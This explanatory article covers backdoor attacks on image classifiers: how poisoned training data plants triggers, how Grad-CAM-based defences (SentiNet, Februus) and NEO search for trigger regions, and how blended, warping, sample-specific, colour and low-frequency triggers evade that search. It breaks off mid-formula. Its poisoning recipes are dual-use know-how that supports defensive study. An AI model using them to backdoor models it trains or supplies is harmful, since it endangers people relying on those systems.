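# Image backdoor triggers that saliency maps cannot locate

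## Backdoors, Grad-CAM and three defences that search for a trigger region

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger. The model works normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains the trigger, it outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. Many early triggers were stickers or small patterns. These are called patch triggers because each occupies one small connected region. Some defences rely on this and search an incoming image for a suspect region, then test the region or cut it out. Some of them guide the search with a saliency map, a heatmap that scores how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. Whole-image triggers alter pixels across the entire picture, so it is far from clear that there is a region for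 these defences to find.

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below and produces grids, called feature maps, that record how strongly each filter responded at each position. The last layers turn these grids into one score per class. Training sets millions of weights and can take weeks on many processors, so users often pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how a dishonest trainer can exploit this.

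### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues attacked a network that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. One of their triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They copied training photographs, added the square to the stop signs and changed the label of each altered copy to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original photographs and the altered copies, without changing its architecture.

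Training looks for the weights that make the total error over all examples as small as possible. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the poisoned version of that search as a sum with two parts:

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j) \right)$$

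Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the label. The $x_i$ are clean images with their true labels $y_i$, and the $\tilde{x}_j$ are images with the trigger and the labels $\tilde{y}_j$ that the attacker gave them. The subscript $\alpha$ is the poisoning ratio, the poisoned share of the training set. Misclassifying stop signs in general would reduce the second sum but increase the first. The yellow square distinguishes the relabelled stop signs from the correctly labelled ones, so the network can fit both groups by learning to respond to the square.

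The backdoored model classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a buyer testing it on clean data would have had no reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues also tried a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, with success rates of 94.2% and 93.7%. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

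BadNets also reports three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, in a variant of the attack that sent triggered signs to a random wrong class. The other neurons behaved as before. This is encouraging for defenders because Grad-CAM, the most widely used saliency method, takes its information from that layer.

The attack also works with small triggers and on classifiers other than deep networks. Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier using a single bright pixel in a corner of the image. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) extends the result to simpler classifiers, including random forests and linear support vector machines, on images of digits and clothing. These classifiers assigned between 96.67% and 100% of triggered images to the attacker's class, and their accuracy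 on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

### Scoring attacks and defences

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly, with any defence switched on. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images from the target class when computing it, because classifying those correctly would count as a successful attack even without a backdoor. Recovery accuracy, which some papers call poison accuracy, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class after the defence has acted.

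The last of these is easy to overlook. A defence that painted every suspicious picture grey would bring attack success close to zero, but the car would still drive past the stop sign. Newer work tends to report all of them together, as *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) does for a defence that operates while the model is in use. For defences that only flag an image and don't change it, papers usually report a true positive rate (the share of attacks flagged) and a true negative rate (the share of clean inputs let through).

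### Grad-CAM and the size of its cells

The simplest saliency map takes the gradient of a class score with respect to every input pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such maps as noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) criticises them for looking much the same whichever class is chosen, and moves the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Feature maps in that layer still have a spatial layout, and they correspond more closely to parts of objects than raw pixels do.

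Take an image and a class $c$. Let $y^c$ be the network's score for that class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The last convolutional layer holds feature maps $A^1, A^2, \ldots$, each a small grid of $Z$ cells. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every map, then averages the gradients within each map. The average serves as the weight $w_k^c$ of that map, or channel, with $p$ numbering the cells:

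$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(p)}$$

Next it adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k \right)$$

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they are 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which ReLU sets to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative cells because these probably belong to other classes; without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the input image to overlay it as a heatmap.

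Stretching a Grad-CAM map to the size of the image smooths it but adds no detail. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (Ridwan, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to the standard network ResNet-50, whose last block gives a 7 × 7 grid for an image 224 pixels wide. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels on a side, about 2% of the picture. A sticker of that size fills one cell if it lines up with the grid and otherwise overlaps up to four. The older networks VGG and AlexNet give 14 × 14 grids, with cells half as wide.

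On small inputs the grid can have very few positions. The blood-smear study *MalariAI* (2026) applied a close relative of Grad-CAM to crops of 64 × 64 pixels, where the last layer had only about 2 × 2 positions. The heatmaps were no better than chance at locating the cell inside the crop. Of the alternatives tried, only one, a layer with a 4 × 4 grid, beat chance by a notable margin. A shallower layer with a grid of the same size did not, so low resolution was only part of the problem.

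Grad-CAM locates even ordinary objects in large photographs only roughly. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every point above 15% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared it with the labelled object in the ImageNet collection. With the network VGG-16, the error rate was 56.51%, which includes the 30.38% of images whose class the network got wrong. The pixel-gradient method had a higher error rate of 61.12%. Two later variants, HiResCAM and LayerCAM, capture detail better by combining gradients and feature maps position by position, without Grad-CAM's averaging step. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses them to explain the predictions of a network that detects animals in aerial photographs. The two saliency-based defences described next both use plain Grad-CAM.

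### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) builds on the observation that a sticker that can fool a classifier on any picture must have features strong enough to override the rest of the picture. The detector finds the most influential region of an input, pastes it onto other pictures and counts how many are then misclassified.

A Grad-CAM map for the predicted class often covers both the sticker and the real object. In a face-recognition example, it covered both the trigger and the face. To separate them, SentiNet first looks for other classes the picture might contain. It cuts the image into segments with selective search, an algorithm that proposes regions from edges and patterns, runs the network on each segment, and keeps the two most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole image. It then computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and for each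 of these two classes, and turns each map into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of that map's maximum intensity. Subtracting either of their masks from the predicted class's mask removes the areas they share, ideally leaving only the sticker.

Because the threshold is relative to the map's own peak, any map that is not blank yields a mask, whether or not the image contains a sticker. The next stage therefore has to distinguish triggers from harmless regions. SentiNet pastes the masked region onto a set of clean test images, 100 in the experiments, and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspect class. A small harmless region rarely changes the output, but a large one may change it by covering the object beneath. As a control, SentiNet also pastes the same shape filled with an inert pattern, such as random noise, and records the network's average confidence. A trigger switches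 many images to the suspect class when pasted with its contents, but confidence stays high when the same shape is filled with noise. A large harmless region lowers confidence even when filled with noise.

Each input becomes a point with two coordinates. SentiNet fits a curve around the points from clean images and flags any input that falls too far outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks in advance.

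Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet flagged 96.22% of attacks (the true positive rate) and let through 95.36% of clean inputs (the true negative rate). These are averages over five tests with digitally inserted stickers, not all equally relevant to backdoors. Two tests used the same face-recognition network, whose weights an attacker had modified after the original training, with two kinds of inert pattern. Another two used adversarial patches, which are stickers that fool a network nobody has tampered with. Only one test used a backdoor planted by poisoned training data, in the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues. SentiNet did worst on that test, with a true positive rate of 85.0% and a true negative rate of 86.9%.

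The authors attribute the lower accuracy on the road-sign network to its coarser heatmap. Grad-CAM had a 12 × 12 grid there, against 16 × 16 in the face network, so the masks probably included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger. A modest loss of resolution may therefore have been enough to reduce accuracy even on a sticker, the easiest kind of trigger to locate.

### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is a locate-and-remove defence, meaning one that searches an input for a suspect region and then removes or replaces it. It is designed for systems that cannot simply reject an input, as a detector can, such as a self-driving car that has to act on a road sign. Every image goes through the procedure, whether or not it carries a trigger.

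Februus computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, scales it from 0 to 1, and covers the most influential region with a box of neutral colour. A sensitivity parameter sets how much to remove. The defender chooses it once per task, picking the value that removes the most while lowering accuracy on held-out clean images by less than two percentage points. The chosen values were 0.7 for everyday objects and for faces, 0.8 for German road signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones.

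Leaving the hole open would lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus fills it by inpainting, which means inferring plausible content from the rest of the picture. The inpainter is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator fills holes and discriminators learn to tell filled images from real ones. Training them against each other improves the filling. Februus uses one discriminator for the whole picture and another for the patched area. The generator learned to repair holes anywhere by training on clean images with masks of random size and position, which required no labels. After inpainting, Februus passes the repaired image to the backdoored model without changing the model.

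Doan and colleagues tested Februus on four datasets, using triggers that included a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a shirt. They poisoned 10% of each training set, though they observed that 1% was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

| Dataset | Attack success, before → after | Recovery accuracy | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 100% → 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% → 90.18% |
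| GTSRB (German road signs) | 100% → 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% → 95.13% |
| BTSR (Belgian road signs) | 100% → 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% → 95.60% |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 100% → 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% → 91.79% |

On both sets of road signs, Februus hurt clean images slightly more than triggered ones, probably because Grad-CAM always picks out a region, even when there is no trigger. Removing the sticker from a triggered sign leaves the sign intact, but on a clean sign the most influential region is part of the sign itself, and the GAN has to reconstruct it.

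Februus can still find a large trigger, but it restores the image less well after removing it. When a Post-it trigger covered 25% of a German road sign image, attack success after Februus was only 1.93%, but accuracy had fallen to 80.61%. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image. Februus worked well against a trigger split into several separate pieces, with attack success of 0.32% on faces. It was less effective against a backdoor that responds to the trigger only on pictures from certain classes, where it cut attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%.

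### NEO

NEO, which Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) present in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, also locates and removes the trigger, but without a saliency map. It covers part of the image and checks whether the predicted class changes, so it needs no gradients or access to the network's internals.

The cover, called a trigger blocker, is a small rectangle in the picture's dominant colour. To find that colour, NEO sorts the pixels into three clusters by their red, green and blue values and takes the centre of the largest cluster. The dominant colour tends to blend with the background and is unlikely to match the trigger, which matters because a yellow blocker would not hide a yellow sticker. NEO places the blocker at up to 400 random positions and records each one where the prediction changes.

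A changed prediction may only mean that the blocker hid something important. Suppose a picture moves from class 7 to class 2 when the blocker covers a certain spot. NEO copies the pixels from under the blocker and pastes them at the same spot onto clean images of class 2. If the prediction changes for more than a preset share of these images, NEO flags the pixels as the trigger. This resembles SentiNet's transplant test. On the face-recognition model, the check eliminated all 39 false alarms from the first stage without losing any real detections.

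NEO then stops searching. It assumes the trigger is in the same place in every poisoned image, so it puts the blocker there on each later input. If the prediction changes, NEO repeats the confirmation and takes the new prediction as the true class.

For the main test, Udeshi and colleagues mixed 50 triggered images with 450 clean ones. NEO detected 38 of the 50 on a road-sign model, 43 on the face model and all 50 on handwritten digits, with false alarms on at most 1.77% of clean images. The fastest reported time, 4.4 milliseconds per image, was for the digits in the most favourable arrangement, with a triggered image early in the stream. On the road signs, when the first triggered image came four fifths of the way through, NEO took more than nine hours to process the 500 images and spent nearly all of that time on the search.

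A further road-sign test shows why recovery accuracy needs its own column, separate from attack success rate. The test used 547 stop signs with the flower trigger added. The model had classified 92.14% of them correctly when they were clean. After NEO's repair, it still classified 39 as speed limits, an attack success rate of 7.1%, but it classified only 443 as stop signs, a recovery accuracy of 80.99%. It classified another 12 as warnings and produced no prediction for the remaining 53.

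### The triggers each defence was built for

All three papers limit their claims to triggers that occupy a region. Chou and colleagues state this limit in their title. SentiNet addresses attacks that are "localized", meaning confined to a small contiguous part of the image, and "universal", meaning made once and reusable on any image. They say that disjoint patches and patches tailored to a single image may defeat it. As a patch was made larger and more transparent, it also fell below SentiNet's detection boundary while keeping a very high success rate.

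SentiNet also reports an experiment on whole-image changes. Noise added across an entire image could make Grad-CAM produce almost any chosen heatmap, including a convincing copy of the one an adversarial patch causes. Noise confined to one area could change the heatmap only near that area. The paper sets the whole-image attack aside because its threat model, the list of powers granted to the attacker, does not include control of every pixel. That is a fair way to define a problem, but it means that SentiNet's reported robustness holds only for an attacker restricted to a patch.

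Doan and colleagues make a similar exclusion. Februus is for triggers that work on any input and that someone could physically place in a scene, such as a tattoo or a lapel flag. Their threat model leaves out perturbation noise of the kind found in adversarial examples and "feature attacks", in which the trigger is a transformation such as a photo filter rather than a stamped pattern. They did try adding noise to whole pictures that already carried a sticker. Strong noise misled Grad-CAM, but it also stopped the sticker from activating the backdoor. This result is weak evidence about backdoors trained from the start to respond to a change in the whole picture, because the noise in this test served only to disguise the sticker.

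Of the three defences, NEO defines its trigger most exactly. The trigger must fit inside a square that covers less than a set percentage of the image, and the estimate of how many random placements the search needs assumes a limit of 10%. When a local trigger was 50% transparent, NEO still detected all the triggered digits and 86% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, so faintness alone does not defeat it. However, Udeshi and colleagues state that NEO is not designed for "distributed" triggers, which break the square rule. Their example is a 2017 paper by Xinyun Chen and colleagues on poisoning attacks, so such triggers had been published before any of the three defences appeared. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still counted sample-specific triggers, which differ from one picture to the next, among the practical gaps in the field.

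## How blended, warping, sample-specific, colour and low-frequency triggers are made

A trigger is in effect a function that takes a clean picture $x$ and returns an altered picture $x'$. For the yellow square on the stop sign, the function overwrites a small block of pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Blending, warping, hidden noise, colour changes and frequency changes can change pixels anywhere in the picture. The poisoning procedure is much the same for all of these triggers.

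How well a region-searching defence works depends on which pixels the trigger function changes. It also depends on whether the change is the same in every image, because SentiNet and NEO both confirm a suspect region by pasting it onto other images.

### Blended triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the distributed trigger that NEO's authors later ruled out of scope. They attacked a face-recognition system and wanted a trigger that a person checking the training images would overlook, so they mixed a fixed pattern into each photograph at low strength:

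$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

Here $t$ is the trigger pattern, an image the same size as the photograph. The blend ratio $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, the pattern has a brightness of 50 at the same position, and the blend ratio is 0.2. The new brightness is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, so the pixel darkens by 30. A pixel that started at 60 would darken by only 2, to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58, and one that started at 50 would not change. In general, a pixel of brightness $x$ changes by $\alpha(t - x)$, where $\alpha$ is the blend ratio and $t$ is the pattern's brightness at that position. So although the pattern and the ratio are the same in every picture, the change to a pixel depends on its original brightness.

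Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon was clearly visible as a watermark, but the noise was still hard to notice. The data were about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the model classified the image as the target person with more than 85% confidence.

The attacker can use a lower blending ratio in the training data than in the attack. A faint pattern is harder to notice if someone inspects the training data, and a stronger one makes the attack succeed more often. In one test, the researchers blended noise into 115 training images at a ratio of 0.2. The attack then succeeded on 53.74% of test images at the same ratio and 97.43% at a ratio of 0.5. The paper's headline result of over 97% success from 115 images therefore depends on the higher ratio in the test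 images. With a ratio of 0.2 in both training and test images, the attack reached 93.15% only with 1,154 poisoned images. The cartoon could be much fainter in training, since a ratio of 0.02 in 115 training images and 0.2 in the test images gave 83.00% success. With 115 poisoned images, clean accuracy stayed between 97.26% and 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

Chen and colleagues doubted that whole-image blending was practical outside the laboratory, because the attacker would have to alter the entire image during the attack. They instead confined the pattern to a pair of glasses.

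### Faintness and spread are separate properties

The version with glasses uses the same blend, but only at some positions:

$$x'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, t_{i,j} + (1-\alpha)\, x_{i,j} & \text{if } (i,j) \notin R \\ x_{i,j} & \text{if } (i,j) \in R \end{cases}$$

$R$ is the set of positions where the pattern is transparent. The ratio $\alpha$ determines how faint the trigger is, and $R$ determines how far it extends. The formula gives the whole-image blend if $R$ is empty, and solid glasses that someone could buy and wear if $\alpha$ is 1.

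An attacker can choose how noticeable a trigger is independently of how much of the image it alters. The yellow square is strong and local, and glasses blended in at a ratio of 0.2 are faint and local. A black-and-white photo filter is obvious and alters the whole image. A slight warp also alters the whole image, but most people miss it.

A faint trigger's area affects how easily a model learns it. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training images at a ratio of 0.2 and used them at full strength in the attack. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%. With medium-sized black-framed reading glasses, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 22.13%. The researchers attribute the difference to the sunglasses covering more of the face, which gives the model more to learn from. With 577 poisoned images, every pair they tried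 had a success rate above 90%.

Later papers use the name "Blended" both for triggers that cover the whole image and for triggers that cover only part of it, which makes their results easy to misread. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), the "Blended Attack" is a white square with a cross in it, 20 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner at 10% strength. It covers less than 1% of a 224-pixel-wide image. The paper compares it with the same square at full strength and with its own trigger, which adds noise to the whole image.

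One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $10 \log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared change over all pixels. A higher value means a fainter trigger, and an increase of 20 means that the typical change is ten times smaller. These are the results on photographs from ImageNet:

| Trigger | Share of the image | PSNR | Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) |
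|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square at full strength | under 1% | 25.6 | 236 |
| Corner square at 10% strength | under 1% | 45.8 | 23 |
| Sample-specific noise | whole image | 27.2 | 83 |

The faintest trigger by both measures is a patch, but PSNR understates how visible it is by averaging over the 99% of the picture that the square leaves unchanged. Converting the values back gives a typical change of roughly 15 levels inside the faint square and 11 levels across the noisy image. Li and colleagues also observe that the square remained quite obvious on dark backgrounds. The square is still a small connected region, so finding it shows only that a defence can handle a faint patch.

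### Warping triggers

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the picture very slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and stretched unevenly. This moves the existing content without adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran chose warping because people readily notice foreign content in an image but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions.

The trigger function is $x' = \mathcal{W}(x, M)$. $M$ is the warping field, which holds one small displacement for every pixel, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the operation that applies it. To create the field, the attacker places a coarse grid of $k \times k$ control points over the image and gives each one a random horizontal and vertical displacement. In the main experiments the grid was only 4 × 4. The published formula for the whole construction is

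$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s)\big)$$

From the inside outwards, $\mathrm{rand}$ draws the random displacements, and $\psi$ divides them by their average absolute size. Multiplying by the strength $s$ then sets their average size. The arrow stands for upsampling, which uses bicubic interpolation to fill in the displacements between the control points, so that they vary smoothly across the picture. Finally, $\phi$ clips any displacements that reach beyond the border, since these could leave a suspicious blank strip.

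$\mathcal{W}$ uses each displacement to find where in the original picture to read the colour for that pixel. The position usually falls between pixels, so $\mathcal{W}$ takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. Suppose a pixel of brightness 100 lies just to the left of one with brightness 200, and its displacement is a quarter of a pixel to the right. Its new value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. In a patch of plain sky where every pixel is 100, the same displacement leaves the value at 100.

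The attacker warps every image with the same field, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. They are largest along edges and zero in perfectly flat areas. This makes a warp awkward for any test that copies pixels from one image to another, because the warped images share only the way their pixels were moved.

Nguyen and Tran rejected simpler distortions such as rotation or a change of perspective. Moving a camera produces the same distortions, so an ordinary photograph could look just like a triggered one. An uneven, elastic warp is less likely to arise by accident.

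Poisoning alone gave high attack success, but the model then tended to learn pixel-level side effects of the warp instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise" mode to the training. For each training image, the procedure picks one of three treatments at random:

- With a probability of 70%, it leaves the image and the label alone.
- With a probability of 10%, it applies the attacker's field $M$ and changes the label to the target class.
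- With a probability of 20%, it applies $M$ plus fresh random displacements and keeps the true label.

The model now trains on many warped images that keep their correct labels. If it responded to warping in general, it would make errors on these images, so it has to distinguish $M$ from similar fields. WaNet assumes that the attacker runs the whole training process and delivers the finished model, which gives the attacker more power than Chen and colleagues assume.

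Attack success was 99.55% on CIFAR-10, 98.78% on German road signs, 99.33% on face attributes and 99.86% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of images whose warp contained the additional random displacements, so it had learned to ignore other warps. Eight CIFAR-10 models with different random fields averaged 99.40% attack success, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so the choice of field made little difference.

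To test how visible the warp was, Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and then showed them 25 original road signs mixed with 25 altered ones. The participants misjudged 28.0% of all the images and 38.6% of the warped ones, where guessing would have given 50%. With a blended trigger, they misjudged only 5.7% of the images. Some warped signs were recognisable because a circle was no longer quite round. Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still succeeded on 96% of the warped ones.

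### Sample-specific noise

A warp has one field for every picture, and a blend has one pattern. Li and colleagues saw such repetition as a weakness, because a defender can look for whatever the triggered images have in common. Their attack, known as ISSBA, computes a new trigger for each picture. They define the property formally. Let $G$ be the function that produces the altered image, and let $T(G(x))$ be the trigger inside it. The attack is sample-specific if

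$$T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)) \quad \text{for all } x_i \neq x_j$$

By this definition blending is not sample-specific, because the pattern $t$ stays the same even though the pixel changes vary.

In ISSBA, $G$ is a neural network borrowed from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. This network, the encoder, takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a nearly identical picture with the string hidden in it as noise. A second network, the decoder, is trained alongside the encoder to recover the string. Training minimises both the decoder's errors and several measures of how much the encoder changes the picture. The noise depends on the picture as well as the string, so it differs from picture to picture even when the string is the same.

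The attacker then needs only the encoder, which takes about 0.2 seconds per image. The decoder is not used to train the classifier, which learns to associate traces of the string with the target class through ordinary training on the poisoned images. Unlike WaNet, the attack requires no control over training beyond inserting poisoned images.

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 ImageNet classes, poisoning 10% of the 100,000 training images. Attack success was 99.5%, and clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a model without a backdoor. On photographs of 100 celebrities, attack success was 100% and clean accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.5%. Poisoning 2% of the training images was enough for more than 95% success on both datasets.

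The encoder also works well on data it was not trained on. An encoder trained only on faces produced triggers for the ImageNet classifier with a success rate of 99.4%. When the researchers gave the encoder images of random noise, the classifier assigned all the resulting images to the target class, so an image's original content seems to matter very little once the trigger is there.

Li and colleagues also tested whether each trigger works only on the image it was made for, by adding the noise that the encoder had made for one test image to another. Attack success dropped from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the face dataset. They suggest that the triggers transfer between faces because faces resemble one another. Triggers that differ from image to image can therefore still be interchangeable. A defence that transplants suspect pixels could in principle work on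 some datasets if it transplanted the entire noise pattern, but SentiNet and NEO transplant only a region.

The noise is "invisible" only in that the pictures look natural. Some pixel values change by about a third of the full brightness range, as the PSNR table shows.

### Colour triggers

A photo filter changes the look of an entire picture without hiding anything in it. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers while testing a method for scanning models for backdoors. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast. The Gotham filter turns it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tint. Liu and colleagues report 99% attack success for such triggers, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

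The paper gives no formula for the filters themselves, but it approximates them with a single layer of arithmetic:

$$x' = [\,x,\ \mathrm{maxpool}(x),\ \mathrm{minpool}(x),\ \mathrm{avgpool}(x)\,] \cdot T$$

The bracket stacks the original picture with three versions that hold the highest, lowest and average values in a small window around each pixel. The weights $T$ combine them into the new picture. The change to each pixel depends on its value and its surroundings, so the same filter alters each picture differently.

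ABS searches for weights $T$ that send ordinary images to one class. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the transformations it found worked on 90% to 100% of Liu and colleagues' held-out test images. A defender can thus reconstruct a whole-image trigger without finding any region. However, ABS does this by examining the neurons of a suspect model, and it produces a description of the filter, which does not show what to cut out of a picture.

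Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, use a simpler change. Each pixel $p_i$ has three colour values, and the trigger $t$ adds the same three numbers to every pixel:

$$p'_i = p_i + t = (p_{i,1}+t_1,\ p_{i,2}+t_2,\ p_{i,3}+t_3)$$

A colour shift of (10, −5, 0) in red, green and blue turns every pixel of (120, 80, 60) into (130, 75, 60), wherever it is and whatever the picture shows. The shift is the same for all original values, except where a colour would leave the permitted range, whereas the change made by a blend depends on the original value.

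The three numbers can refer to coordinates other than red, green and blue. Jiang and colleagues present their main results in LUV, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for colour. The conversion from LUV to red, green and blue is not linear, so a uniform shift in LUV changes the red, green and blue values of differently coloured pixels by slightly different amounts.

A large colour shift looks unnatural, and a small one is hard for the model to learn. To balance the two, the attack uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method that moves many candidate shifts towards the best ones found so far. It scores each candidate by how easily a briefly trained substitute model learns it, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. It also penalises candidates that make the pictures look too different from the originals.

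With 5% of the training images poisoned, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 97.55%, and clean accuracy was 89.77%, compared with 90.05% without an attack. On ImageNet, attack success was 98.16%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 71.67% to 69.11%. When the three numbers that define the shift were chosen at random, the attack still succeeded 92.02% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.09% on ImageNet, so the search improves the trigger but isn't essential.

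Jiang and colleagues also ran older attacks for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a photo filter had an attack success rate of 99.14%. WaNet had a success rate of 96.14% and a clean accuracy of 91.92%, both somewhat lower than Nguyen and Tran had reported.

Colour triggers can also work through a camera. *Kaleidoscope* describes an attack that designs a filter for a particular model, and reports success rates above 84% in the physical world under different lighting and camera angles. Februus's exclusion of photo filters therefore cannot be justified on the grounds that they exist only in software.

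### The discrete cosine transform

The remaining family is easier to describe in terms of frequencies than in terms of pixels. The discrete cosine transform, which the JPEG format uses for compression, expresses a picture as a sum of striped and chequered patterns. Each pattern is a product of two cosine waves, one horizontal and one vertical. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, give the transform as

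$$D_{k_x,k_y} = w(k_x)\,w(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} g_{x,y}\,\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N_1}\left(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k_x\right]\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N_2}\left(y+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k_y\right]$$

In this formula $g_{x,y}$ is the brightness of the pixel at position $(x,y)$ in an image of $N_1 \times N_2$ pixels, and the factors $w$ are scaling constants. The coefficient $D_{k_x,k_y}$ measures how much of one pattern the image contains. The numbers $k_x$ and $k_y$ give the pattern's frequency, which is how rapidly it alternates in each direction. When both are zero, the pattern is flat and the coefficient is proportional to the average brightness. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies describe edges, texture and noise.

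The inverse transform rebuilds the picture by multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding up the results, so one coefficient affects many pixels. In a row of four pixels, for example, the slowest wave that isn't flat has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. Adding it with a strength of 10 changes the pixels by about +9, +4, −4 and −9. The fastest wave has the values 0.38, −0.92, 0.92 and −0.38, so adding it at the same strength changes them by about +4, −9, +9 and −4. Both waves affect all four pixels, but the slow one changes neighbours by similar amounts, while the fast one changes them in opposite directions.

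The same holds in two dimensions. If the sides of a block are powers of two, such as 8 or 32 pixels, none of the cosines is exactly zero at any pixel, so changing any one coefficient changes every pixel in the block. If the transform covers the whole picture, the change extends across the whole picture. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers may erase some of the smallest changes.

A trigger that uses only a few low frequencies cannot fit into a small spot, because low-frequency patterns vary gradually across the entire block or image. A small sticker with sharp edges contains a wide range of frequencies, including high ones.

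### Smooth and low-frequency triggers

Low frequencies dominate in photographs. The average spectrum falls off roughly with the square of the frequency, because colours mostly change gradually and sharp edges are relatively rare. Zeng and colleagues compared this spectrum with those of images carrying triggers from earlier attacks and found that all the triggers added strong high-frequency components. These came from the edges of stickers and, in the Hello Kitty blend, from mixing two unrelated pictures, which increases the differences between neighbouring pixels.

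Zeng and colleagues then built a detector that uses only the frequencies. They trained it on clean pictures and on copies altered in generic ways, such as with random blocks, noise or shadows, but not on the actual triggers. It found 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10 it caught 96.30% of the blended ones, compared with 30.90% for a detector that received the pixels directly. A trigger that spreads over the whole picture can therefore still be easy to detect if the defender only wants to know whether it is there.

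The next step was a trigger without these traces. The obvious method is to take an existing pattern and blur it with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. This worked poorly: average attack success was 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%, from a baseline of 85.50%. Zeng and colleagues instead built up a smooth pattern $r$ step by step, with two operations:

$$r = \delta * g, \qquad x' = \mathcal{M}(x + \lambda r)$$

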